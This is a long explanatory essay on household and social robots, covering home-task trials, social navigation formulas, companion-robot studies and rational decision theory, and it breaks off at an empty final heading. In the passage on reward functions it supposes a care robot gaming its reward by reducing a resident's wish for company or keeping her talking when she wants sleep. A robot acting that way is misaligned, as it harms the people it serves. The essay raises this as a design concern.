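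Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the strict rules. To tidy a room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners lay within an inch of one another. Partly finished tasks counted as failures, as did any attempt in which a person intervened for safety.

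The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also tested a version with the same design and task data, but without pretraining on Index, its collection of videos of people at work. That version completed 9%. The grading was blind, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

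Scoring only whole tasks makes the difference in skill between the versions look larger. Suppose their overall success rates, 56% and 9%, applied to tidying rooms of 14 toys, and each toy was handled independently. The versions would then succeed with about 96% and 84% of individual toys.

The trial also reveals little about whether the robot follows instructions. Figure adapted the pretrained model to the three tasks and used one fixed version of the network for each, so a version trained to fold towels might fold them regardless of the instruction.

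The press has also reported a much lower success rate. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) as the source of the failure rate in the headline. The number appears to come from BEHAVIOR-1K, Stanford's simulated benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, though some press reports describe its results as if robots had worked in real homes. Its failure rate can't be compared directly with Figure's, because the tasks are different and simulated cloth or water may be easier or harder to handle than real cloth or water.

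### Would more data close the gap?

Figure's answer is yes. Its *Introducing Index* has a section headed "Generalization is a Data Problem" and describes how the company pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. When it was published, they were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, and Figure had committed to spending over $1 billion on data and computing in the following year.

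The trial in 30 homes is good evidence for this view, since pretraining was the only difference between the two versions. None of the test tasks made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, so the benefit probably didn't come just from watching many people do those tasks. 爱范儿 reports that success rose predictably with the amount of pretraining data, as it does for language models. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as the previous model, yet did as well in unfamiliar homes as that model had done at a single site where Figure had collected data. Rivière and Denain cite independent support from the Toyota Research Institute, which found that a pretrained model, once fine-tuned, matched or beat specialised ones on nearly every task.

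Rodney Brooks, who developed the subsumption architecture, disagrees. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that people depend on touch to handle objects, and that videos don't record it. A film of someone picking up a cup doesn't show how hard their fingers pressed or when the handle began to slip. If Brooks is right, collecting more video won't supply that information.

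Robots have since done some tasks that seemed to require touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of the "Olympic" tasks says he had expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after enough demonstrations, and he now says he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. But they succeeded only about half the time across these tasks. Rivière and Denain also point out that the robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. These results count against the claim that robots need touch to do such tasks, but Brooks could still be right that cameras aren't enough for the 99% reliability that robots achieve in warehouses.

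The results of Jiang and colleagues raise a separate question about what kind of data a robot needs. A million more videos in which the ketchup always goes into the basket would not teach a network to respond to the word "ketchup". It needs videos of people doing different things in the same room after different requests. Index may provide some of these, because Figure counts 373 tasks and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours of video, or at least three tasks per environment on average.

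However, people at home mostly do what the scene suggests, such as washing the dishes when the sink is full. Figure also adds text descriptions to the videos afterwards, so the descriptions may not match what anyone asked for. A considerate person might leave the dishes until later because someone is asleep in the next room. A robot could learn this from a video of a person walking away from a full sink only if the description mentioned the sleeper.

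## What would a robot have to compute to be sociable?

People who ask for a sociable robot could mean at least three things. They may want it to avoid disturbing anyone, to coordinate with people on shared tasks, or to keep them company. These aims can conflict, since a robot that avoids disturbing people by staying away from them can't keep them company. Each aim is also harder to measure than the one before. A laser scanner can record how close a robot came to someone's chair. Deciding whether a robot and a person handed over a cup smoothly takes more judgement, and companionship can be measured, if at all, only through questionnaires some weeks later.

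In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) warn that "social navigation" could become a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that contains several concepts. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its destination while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps improves. Most of the mathematics in this field concerns keeping that experience from getting worse.

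### Distances and forces

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the term *proxemics* for the study of the distances people keep from one another. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), he divided the space around a person into an intimate zone, which extends to about 0.45 m, a personal zone, which extends to about 1.2 m, and social and public zones beyond. A robot with a range sensor can easily apply these numbers, but Hall based them mostly on middle-class adults in the northeastern United States and didn't present them as universal.

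Zones have sharp edges, while discomfort probably grows gradually as someone approaches. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe walking with a smooth formula instead. A pedestrian's change in velocity is the sum of several "forces":

F = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(walls)

In the first term, e is the direction of the destination, v₀ the speed at which the pedestrian would like to walk, v the actual velocity, and τ the time taken to return to the preferred velocity after a disturbance. In the simulations, v₀ averaged 1.34 m/s and τ was 0.5 s, so an average pedestrian starting from rest accelerates at 2.68 m/s². The other terms push the pedestrian away from people and walls. For a person who is sitting still at distance r, the push is

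f(r) = (V/σ) × e^(−r/σ), with V = 2.1 m²/s² and σ = 0.3 m

In this model, the push away from another person is 1.56 m/s² at 0.45 m, but only 0.13 m/s² at 1.2 m. Around a walking person, the region of equal push is an ellipse stretched along their direction of travel, because they need room for their next step. Anything outside a pedestrian's 200° field of view has half the effect. The full model also includes attraction, for example to friends or shop windows.

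Helbing and Molnár describe these forces, which are not physical, as a measure of a pedestrian's motivation to act. With suitable values, simulated crowds sorted themselves into lanes, and two groups meeting at a narrow door went through in alternating bursts. No simulated pedestrian planned this, so something like taking turns can emerge from a formula that doesn't represent turns.

A designer can use the same formula to steer a robot as if it were another pedestrian. Suppose the resident and her visitor sit facing each other, 2 m apart, and the tea robot's course runs midway between them. The sideways pushes from the two people cancel out. The pushes against the robot's direction of travel total at most about 0.15 m/s², which slows it by less than 0.1 m/s. Because the formula accounts for each person separately and has no term for what they are doing together, the robot rolls through their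 conversation at almost full speed.

### Between the talkers or around them

A *social cost map* can include the conversation. It divides the floor into small cells and gives each a penalty, and a planner finds the route with the lowest total. Ordinary floor might have a penalty of 1 per metre. Cells close to a person have higher penalties, and the designer can add a high-penalty patch between two people who face each other.

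Suppose the route between two people talking is 4 m long, the route around them is 7 m, and passing between them adds a penalty P. The robot compares 4 + P with 7, so it goes around if P is greater than 3. The designer sets P to 4, so the robot behaves well by going around.

The home then moves the robot to a larger lounge, where the direct route is still 4 m but the detour is 12 m. With the same penalty of 4, the direct route totals 4 + 4 = 8, which is less than 12, so the robot goes between the talkers. The interruption is just as annoying to them as in the first room.

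In the larger lounge, the designer needs a penalty above 8 to make the robot go around the two people talking. But if the only detour is 30 m long, through the corridor, a robot with a penalty of 9 will go between them again. A penalty above 26 would prevent this, but the tea would cool while the robot carried it 30 m to avoid a brief interruption. Most people would probably prefer the robot to say "excuse me" and go between them. The acceptable length of a detour depends on the conversation, the tea and who is waiting for it, so no single penalty suits every room. A map that assigns penalties only to places also leaves out the option of waiting for a pause in the conversation.

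Francis and colleagues put the same difficulty in general terms. They list seven things that a robot should optimise besides reaching its destination:

- safety
- comfort
- legibility, meaning that people can tell what the robot is about to do
- politeness
- social competency, or following conventions such as which side to pass on
- understanding what others are doing
- proactivity, or taking the initiative to prevent a problem

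Their eighth principle is context, which determines how much each of the others matters. One way to write this is

cost of a path = w₁(c) × cost₁ + … + w₇(c) × cost₇

where c is the context. A hospital robot bringing an emergency drug should give politeness a low weight, while one delivering post in the same corridor should not. A delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a robot that guides them. But the formula doesn't say how to calculate the weights. Francis and colleagues call the best way of weighting measures an open question, and consider it a challenge even to define context precisely enough for a robot to identify it.

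### Why a cautious robot may stop moving

A man is walking towards the robot in the 3 m wide corridor outside the lounge. The robot predicts his path, but the prediction is less certain further ahead. Suppose the standard deviation of his predicted sideways position grows by 0.3 m each second, reaching 0.9 m after 3 seconds. A band of two standard deviations on each side, which contains his position about 95% of the time, is then 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 m wide, wider than the corridor. If the planner must keep the robot out of this band, it finds no path and the robot stops, although the man would have stepped aside.

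Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that better forecasts of each person's path aren't enough to solve it. Suppose two carers approach side by side, each half a metre wide, and the robot has a perfect forecast of where they would walk if it weren't there. They would leave 0.75 m next to each wall and 0.5 m between them. A robot that needs 0.8 m will still freeze. In practice, one of the carers would move over 5 cm without thinking, but the forecast leaves this out.

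The remedy is to predict the robot's path and the person's path together:

p(r, h) ∝ ψ(r, h) × p(r) × p(h)

Here r is the robot's path and h the person's. The factor ψ is close to 0 for pairs of paths that would bring them together, and close to 1 for pairs that keep them apart. Suppose the man in the corridor is equally likely to walk on the window side or the wall side. If the robot treats his choice as independent of its own, it has a 50% chance of meeting him whichever side it takes. Now let ψ be 0.02 if they take the same side and 1 if they take opposite sides. If the robot takes the window side, the chance that he takes it too is 0.02 / (0.02 + 1), or about 2%, and the robot can proceed.

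The robot can move only because the model assumes that this man will give way, not because it has learned anything new about him. If he is looking at his phone, or has a walking frame and can't easily change course, the real chance of meeting may still be 50%. The robot therefore has to check early whether he is moving over. Always relying on people to step aside may also be unfair, because frail residents will end up having to avoid the robot.

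*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) relied less on people's cooperation. Its robot predicted pedestrians' paths, marked the area where it was likely to freeze or get in the way, and steered around that area. Limits on how sharply it could turn kept nearby obstacles within its sensors' view. In difficult scenarios, freezing fell by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. The method needs space to go around, which a 3 m corridor may not offer.

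### Models that choose a socially acceptable path

Vision-language models may be able to detect social situations in an image that a fixed penalty doesn't account for. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) describes a robot that draws several possible paths on its camera image. A model then selects the path that interrupts people's activities least and outputs a reason. A separate controller sets the speed, so the robot can keep moving while the model runs. In either lounge, such a model could recognise two people in conversation and select the route around them without a designer having to set a penalty.

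The original design used GPT-4o, which was slow, so the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate its judgements, with 4,851 images for training and 574 for validation. The smaller model makes the robot faster, but it also reproduces GPT-4o's mistakes.

Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025), in *SocialNav-MoE*, also wanted speed, and built a small model because large ones take too long and use too much energy on a robot. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *E-SocialNav*, trained another small model on a fairly small set of human-annotated scenes. It beat GPT-4o and Claude at choosing the right action and at producing text close in meaning to the annotators' own. The large models had not been trained on such annotations, which makes the result less surprising. It does show that a small model can learn a particular group's judgements, which would be useful in a care home whose staff agree on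 what they want.

A scene often allows more than one acceptable action. The tea robot could wait by the door or go behind the sofa. *MAction-SocialNav* (2025) therefore trained a model to propose several actions, using scenes that two people had annotated. This model also did better than GPT-4o and Claude, which had no special training. But the test set contained only 79 scenes, so a simple success rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

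*SocialNav* (2025) reports a larger difference. In environments not seen during training, its model scored 82.5 and 82.9 on two measures of social compliance, while an earlier system, CityWalker, scored 36.1 and 36.6. In the paper's examples, the model kept to pavements and walkways, while CityWalker took shortcuts through restricted areas. Keeping to walkways is a social convention, but a robot can follow it without detecting people.

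Other systems keep the older methods and put a model above them. In *LISN* (2025), GPT-4o runs in a slow loop and adjusts a fast planner based on the social force model. In principle, this could supply the missing term for a conversation, though the experiments were only in simulation. *DreamToNav* (2026) turns an instruction such as "keep a safe distance" into a detailed description, and another model uses that description to generate a video for the robot's planning. According to the paper, nobody has to tune a cost map, but the distance now depends on what looks safe in the generated video, so a carer who thinks the robot comes too close has no number to change.

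### When measured distances and people's ratings disagree

Researchers evaluate social navigation either by calculating measures from the robot's path or by asking people. Francis and colleagues report that surveys of the field have found close to a hundred measures. The most widely accepted one for ordinary navigation is *success weighted by path length*. For a robot that reaches its destination, this is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. In the first lounge, a robot that drives between the talkers scores 4/4 = 1, and one that politely goes around them scores 4/7, or about 0.57, because its route is less efficient.

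Another measure, *personal space compliance*, is based on how much of the trip the robot spends within half a metre of a person. Suppose one robot says "excuse me" and squeezes past the visitor, coming that close for 3 seconds of a one-minute trip. Another stands 0.6 m behind the resident's head for the whole minute. By this measure, the first robot is too close 5% of the time and the second never is, but the resident would probably much prefer the first.

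Francis and colleagues point out that standard measures also ignore signals such as the first robot's "excuse me", and so underrate the social ability of robots that can speak or display their intentions.

When a robot and people stay a good distance apart, the people may be the ones keeping that distance. Some participants at the symposium behind the paper had seen robots collide with visitors after a good record around the development team. The developers had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the robots' way. A log of distances from their time together would have made the robots look considerate.

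Francis and colleagues describe ratings by people who experience the robot directly as the gold standard, but these ratings also depend on who gives them. Symposium participants reported that staff who worked with the robots every day forgave the most errors, followed by robot researchers, then people unfamiliar with robots. A passer-by may care only about discomfort, while someone receiving an object from the robot may want to know exactly how it will move. Asking for more detailed feedback also disturbs the situation more, and a questionnaire after every interaction would soon lower the robot's ratings.

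Francis and colleagues advise using calculated measures in simulation to reject bad designs, then testing the rest with validated surveys of real people. They found no convincing way to show that one measure is better than another. To find out how well distances predict ratings, researchers would need a large set of encounters with data on both, which the team lists as future work.

Cultural differences make it harder to apply results from one place in another. Some differences are arbitrary, like whether people pass on the left or the right, and the robot only has to learn the local convention. Others would change the distances, and therefore the thresholds in the measures. Francis and colleagues cite reviews of cultural norms in social robotics that concluded the field needs more work.

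### Taking turns and handing over a cup

So far the robot could succeed by keeping out of people's way. When it has to coordinate with them, both must adjust to each other, and timing matters more than distance.

Conversation is the most demanding case. Conversation analysts have found that people typically start speaking about a fifth of a second after the previous speaker finishes. Preparing even a short reply takes longer than that, so listeners must predict when a sentence will end while still hearing it. If a robot waits for one second of silence, the visitor will usually have already replied. If its designer shortens the wait to 0.3 seconds, the robot will speak whenever someone stops to think of a word. Gemini Robotics ER 2's average timing error on video was almost five times as long as the typical gap between speakers.

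*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews with 17 people in London and 8 patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot that used a language model. The participants saw potential for companionship, but their concerns included slow responses, turn-taking and the depth of the conversation.

A robot that can estimate whether a speaker has finished must still decide when to interrupt. One simple rule is to speak if

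benefit of speaking now > probability that the speaker hasn't finished × harm of cutting them off

Suppose the benefit of offering the tea now is 1, the harm of cutting the visitor off is 5, and the chance that he has more to say is 0.4. The expected harm is 2, which exceeds the benefit, so the robot waits. If he then looks up at the robot, the chance might fall to 0.1 and the expected harm to 0.5, so it speaks. If the kitchen is on fire, the benefit is so large that the robot should speak even if he has more to say. The rule is sensible, but the 1 and the 5 depend on context, like the penalty for driving between the chairs. The robot can't set them from the length of a pause alone, because the visitor's joke and his bad news may produce pauses of the same length.

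People also coordinate when they meet in a corridor. Suppose a robot and a person have both moved to the same side, and each then switches sides with probability q at every step. They get past each other only if exactly one switches, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), or at most one half. If both always switch, they remain stuck. The robot can do better by staying where it is and making its choice obvious, so that the person only has to step aside once. Francis and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot showed people in advance how it would signal its intentions in a hallway, which significantly reduced the number of conflicts.

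When a robot hands someone a cup, the two share a goal that neither can achieve alone, whereas a robot and a person passing in a corridor have separate destinations. To hand over the cup, the robot has to hold it where the person can reach it, detect that the person is taking it, and let go at the right moment.

When the robot hands over a cup of tea, a force sensor in its wrist can measure how much of the weight it is still carrying. If the full cup weighs half a kilogram, the sensor registers about 5 newtons at first, and the designer might program the robot to let go when the reading falls below 1 newton. But if the resident's hand trembles, the reading may drop for a tenth of a second before she has a firm grip, and the robot will drop the hot tea in her lap. Requiring the reading to stay below 1 newton for half a second prevents this, but the visitor, whose grip is firm, will then have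 to tug at the cup. The robot has to estimate each person's grip while that person is adjusting it to the robot.

The robot could avoid the problem by putting the cup on the table, as it does in most versions of the tea example. That is safer and probably the right choice for hot drinks, but it removes one of the few things the robot and the resident would have done together.

### Do companion robots make good company?

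Researchers have tested robots as companions in care homes and private homes, mostly by comparing people's questionnaire answers before and after they spend time with a robot. The results are mixed. According to Market Business News, a 2025 *Geriatric Nursing* review of 41 studies found benefits for depression and quality of life, as well as concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered several kinds of care robot, including robots for physical assistance and health management, so the benefits can't all be attributed to companionship.

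Randomised trials give less reason for confidence. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* combined five trials that measured quality of life in a total of 472 people. The average benefit was small, at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.71. The trials also differed a lot. A new trial's result would be expected to fall between −0.86 and 1.16, so a care home that introduced a robot couldn't be sure it would help rather than harm.

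In the largest of these trials, with 220 people, the researchers found no significant change in social or physical frailty. In another, people at a day-care centre who spent time with PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal, ended up with a slightly worse quality of life than the comparison group. In a third, the researchers found a benefit only among residents with severe dementia. That difference may be real, but researchers who examine several subgroups will sometimes find one by chance.

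The most favourable result came from CARESSES, a care-home trial of robots whose software took account of residents' cultures. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* reports that over two weeks, emotional wellbeing improved among residents with the culturally adapted robot, did not change among those with a robot that lacked the adaptation, and fell among those who received only usual care. The significant differences reported for emotional wellbeing were between having a robot and having none, so they do not establish that the cultural adaptation itself helped. Part of that difference came from the decline in the group without robots, and the trial was exploratory.

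Results outside care homes also vary. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received a care robot. Social isolation, loneliness and depression improved more in the group with robots. Fifteen people who used LOVOT, another companion robot, also became less lonely, but that study had no comparison group. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups of people who used a third robot, Hyodol, but not by a statistically significant amount.

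*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found eight suitable studies, which lasted only 2 to 12 weeks. A robot may be interesting simply because it is new. *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness* found three studies in which people's enjoyment of the robot, or their impression that it was acting for itself, declined over time. A resident may live with her robot for years, and a 12-week trial can't show whether she will still want it after that long.

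It is also unclear what makes a robot successful. PARO appeared in 22 of the 69 studies in *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, more than any other robot. People hold and stroke it. It doesn't drive around the room or bring anything, so it never has to choose a path or wait for a pause to offer tea. If PARO comforts someone, we learn little about whether better navigation or turn-taking would make another robot better company. Physical warmth and having something to look after may matter more.

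In other cases, the company may come from people. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, gave older people in and around Tokyo a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. It reminded them of daily tasks and helped them converse with their families or with human operators. If such a robot makes someone less lonely, that may be largely because a daughter now sends more messages. This may be just as good or better for the user, but the robot then has to compute how to arrange company rather than how to provide it.

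Engineers might try to turn these outcomes into a reward function. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* explains that loneliness arises from a gap between the social connections people have and those they want. A robot rewarded for narrowing this gap could help a resident see more of her friends, but it would receive the same reward if it got her used to wanting less connection.

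The measurements also come too rarely to guide individual actions. If a robot spends half an hour a day with someone for four weeks and makes a choice every 10 seconds, it makes about 5,000 choices. A questionnaire at the end gives one change in score for all of them, which doesn't show whether the robot should have waited for a visitor to finish on a particular day. A designer could reward something the robot can measure continuously, such as how long the resident talks to it, but training would then favour a robot that keeps her talking when she would rather go to sleep.

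## What would a robot have to compute to be rational?

Rationality, unlike sociality, has a standard definition. A rational agent takes the action with the highest *expected utility*, given what it has observed. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model of AI and traces it from Aristotle to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who based it on axioms in 1944. A planner that finds the shortest route and a policy trained to collect reward both fit the model.

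### A choice between two routes

For an action a and observations e, the expected utility is

EU(a | e) = Σ P(o | a, e) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o.

Suppose the tea robot has a full cup and two routes to the resident. The short one passes the visitor's feet, and the long one goes behind the sofa. Tea that arrives hot has a utility of 10, lukewarm tea 8 and a spill −20. The visitor has stretched out his legs, so the robot estimates a 10% chance of a spill on the short route and 2% on the long one:

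- Short route: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Long route: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−20) = 7.44

The robot should go behind the sofa. If it saw the visitor tuck his feet under his chair, the chance of a spill on the short route might fall to 3%. The short route would then have an expected utility of 9.1, and the robot should take it. If the robot spilled the tea anyway, its choice would still have been rational.

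The answer also depends on the utility of −20 for a spill. If it were −5, the short route would score 8.5 and the long one 7.74, even with the visitor's legs in the way. The definition of rationality doesn't favour either value. A robot with a utility of +100 for spills would be rational to choose the route on which it was most likely to trip. Russell quotes Aristotle: "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." In the standard model, people supply the ends, so a robot told only to act rationally has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

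### Why the definition is not a procedure

Even with the right utilities, a robot needs time to work out which action is best. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish *perfect rationality*, which means taking the best action at every instant, from *calculative rationality*, which means eventually finding the action that was best when the calculation began. A calculatively rational chess program would choose the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and run out of time. They argue that no program on an ordinary computer could play tournament chess with perfect rationality.

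Chess players can at least see the whole board. A robot in a lounge has to act without knowing the complete state, and the standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has:

- a set of states, actions and possible observations
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′
- O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o after that
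- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Since the robot doesn't know the state, it keeps a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to each state. After each action and observation, it updates the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

On another afternoon, the resident is alone with her eyes closed. The robot starts with a 50% belief that she is asleep. It can offer her tea, come back later, or first listen to her breathing for a few seconds. Offering tea has a reward of 10 if she is awake and −10 if it wakes her. Coming back later has a reward of 2 in either case, and listening subtracts 1 from the reward. The microphone detects slow breathing 80% of the time when she is asleep and 30% when she is awake.

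Offering tea at once has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so a robot that couldn't listen should come back later. If it listens and detects slow breathing, its belief that she is asleep rises to 0.4/0.55, or 73%, and it should still come back later. If it listens and doesn't detect slow breathing, the belief falls to 0.1/0.45, or 22%, and offering tea has an expected reward of about 5.6. These two results have probabilities of 55% and 45%, so listening first has an expected reward of 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 5.6 − 1, or about 2.6. Although listening doesn't itself help serve the tea, this is higher than the expected reward of either other choice.

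This calculation looks only one observation ahead. With three actions and two possible observations at every step, a ten-step plan has to specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. There are 3¹⁰²³ such plans, or about 10⁴⁸⁸. Good algorithms avoid checking every plan, but there is probably a limit to how much computation they can save.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the difficulty comes from observing the state only partly. If the agent can observe the state fully, the time needed to compute the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube. If the agent observes the state only partly, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, even when the number of steps is finite and fixed in advance. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with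 a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists expect such problems to take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

Their other result is that, even with unlimited preparation, an agent most likely cannot apply the best policy efficiently while it is working. Solving the problem once on a large computer and installing the answer in every robot would therefore probably not remove the difficulty.

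Being good company has no fixed number of steps, and for problems that go on indefinitely, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no program can determine in every case whether some policy achieves more than a given expected reward. They started from a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. Computer scientists already knew that no program can determine, for every such machine, whether some string makes it finish in an accepting state with more than a given probability. If each symbol stands for an action and the robot observes nothing useful as it acts, the string is a plan.

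Engineers often give later rewards less weight, which makes an approximate answer possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Everything after the first 44 steps then adds less than 0.1 to a total that could reach 10, so the robot can ignore it. The exact question remains undecidable, but *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) extends that result to approximate answers only for problems without such discounting. If each step lasts a second, however, a robot with this discount gives almost no weight to anything more than a minute away.

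All these results concern the worst case, and a laptop can almost instantly solve the problem of the resident whose eyes are closed. But the results rule out a general method that is both exact and fast.

### Knowing what to ignore

A POMDP also needs a list of states, and somebody has to decide what to include. The list for the resident with her eyes closed had only "asleep" and "awake". It left out the colour of her cardigan, the weather and the football on television, any of which might matter on another day.

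The *frame problem* began as a technical difficulty in describing actions in logic. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) gives the example of a lamp. Pressing a switch changes whether the lamp is lit, and selling it changes who owns it. A program can't deduce from these two statements that a lit lamp stays lit when it is sold. With 50 actions and 200 facts, nearly all of the 10,000 combinations would need a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged. STRIPS avoids this by assuming that every fact missing from an action's lists stays as it was. Logicians have found other solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

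Philosophers use the term more broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it refers to the question of how to account for people's apparent ability to decide on the basis of what is relevant without explicitly considering everything that isn't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate after the robot has acted.

Suppose the tea robot has stored 10,000 facts and can check one for relevance in a millisecond. Checking them all takes ten seconds, most of it spent on facts like the age of the carpet. Checking facts one at a time also misses those that matter only in combination. A car horn outside has no bearing on the tea by itself, and the fact that the visitor ordered a taxi may not either. Together they mean that he is about to leave and the robot needn't bring him a cup. There are about 50 million pairs of facts, and checking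 every pair would take nearly 14 hours. The robot could save time by skipping the irrelevant pairs, but only if it already knew which ones they were.

Lormand thinks the philosophical versions of the frame problem are only superficially related to the original, and he doubts that they are a fundamental objection to computational models of mind. People somehow deal with the problem, and on one view emotions help them do it.

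Training a network partly solves the problem of working out which inputs are relevant. In π0.5, training has already set how strongly each kind of input affects the motion, so the robot doesn't need to check its inputs for relevance one at a time. But training can set this wrongly. The networks that kept fetching ketchup when Jiang and colleagues asked for milk had in effect learned that the object's name was mostly irrelevant.

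### Good enough, and how good that is

In the 1950s, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed that an agent with limited time should *satisfice*, or take the first option that is good enough. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the example of someone who is choosing among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the other five.

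In simple cases one can calculate how good is good enough. Suppose the robot needs somewhere to put the cup. There are plenty of spots, each with a quality between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and inspecting a spot costs c. If the best spot so far has quality z, the next one is better with probability 1 − z, and then by (1 − z)/2 on average. Another inspection is worthwhile only while (1 − z)²/2 is greater than c, so the robot should accept the first spot with a quality of at least

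z = 1 − √(2c)

With c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. The robot inspects five spots on average and accepts one with an average quality of 0.9, for a net result of 0.9 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.8. If it inspected twenty spots and took the best, it would find an average quality of about 0.95, but the inspections would subtract 0.4, for a net result of about 0.55.

Satisficing with a suitable threshold can therefore be the best possible strategy, and Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof of this for a class of problems in which information is costly. Russell and Subramanian object that this kind of analysis adjusts only the threshold, not the rest of the design. For example, the tea robot might do better if it skipped the search and always used the table by the resident's right hand.

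### The best program for this machine

Alternatively, the robot could choose its computations the way it chooses its actions, by their expected benefit. Russell and Subramanian call this *metalevel rationality*. But choosing the best computation also takes computation, and is often harder than solving the original problem.

They propose *bounded optimality* instead, in which the thing to optimise is the whole program:

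l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here E is the set of environments the robot might face, with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in them. Some program must score highest, so the machine can always meet this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. V already accounts for delays, because a program that takes so long that the tea gets cold is scored on the utility of cold tea.

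Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures, which could be three ways for the tea robot to decide how to serve. The first takes 2 seconds and produces a choice worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the visitor is certain to get up in 8 seconds, the robot should run only the third. If instead he is equally likely to get up at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the robot must act as soon as he does, the third has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the first and then the second is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, because there is a 50% chance that only the first has finished when he gets up and a 30% chance that both have. Running the second alone is equally good.

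The best program therefore depends on how visitors behave, which the designer may not know. Russell and Subramanian show that a faster computer can make up for not knowing. The robot runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8, and so on. Whatever the true deadline t is, one of these numbers is at least t and less than 2t. The programs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total, so a computer four times as fast finishes them all before the deadline.

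Their proofs cover only very simple agents, such as a mail-sorting machine, and they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for anything more complicated. Training a VLA can be seen as a rough search of the same kind, since it looks for good settings of a network that a particular computer can run. But π0.5 learned its motions by matching demonstrations, not by maximizing the utility of what happens in the lounge. Even a program that performs best on average across many homes can perform badly in one of them.

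Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to people under the name *resource rationality*. The best heuristic h for a decision is

h* = argmax ( E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental effort] )

over the heuristics that a person's brain can carry out. They don't suggest that people solve this equation before each decision. On their account, evolution, learning and development have usually solved it already and left people with simple rules. This could explain what *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes as a paradox: people look irrational to psychologists but impressively efficient to computer scientists.

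The evidence that people are resource-rational is mixed. In one set of experiments that Lieder and Griffiths review, people gathered more evidence than was optimal before deciding. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building theories and say it is too early to know how well people meet the standard. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from proposing the method to claiming that people are resource-rational. Engineers can use the theory either way. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recommends it for predicting what people near a robot will do, whereas simpler models treat people as rational with some random noise.

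### When should the robot stop computing?

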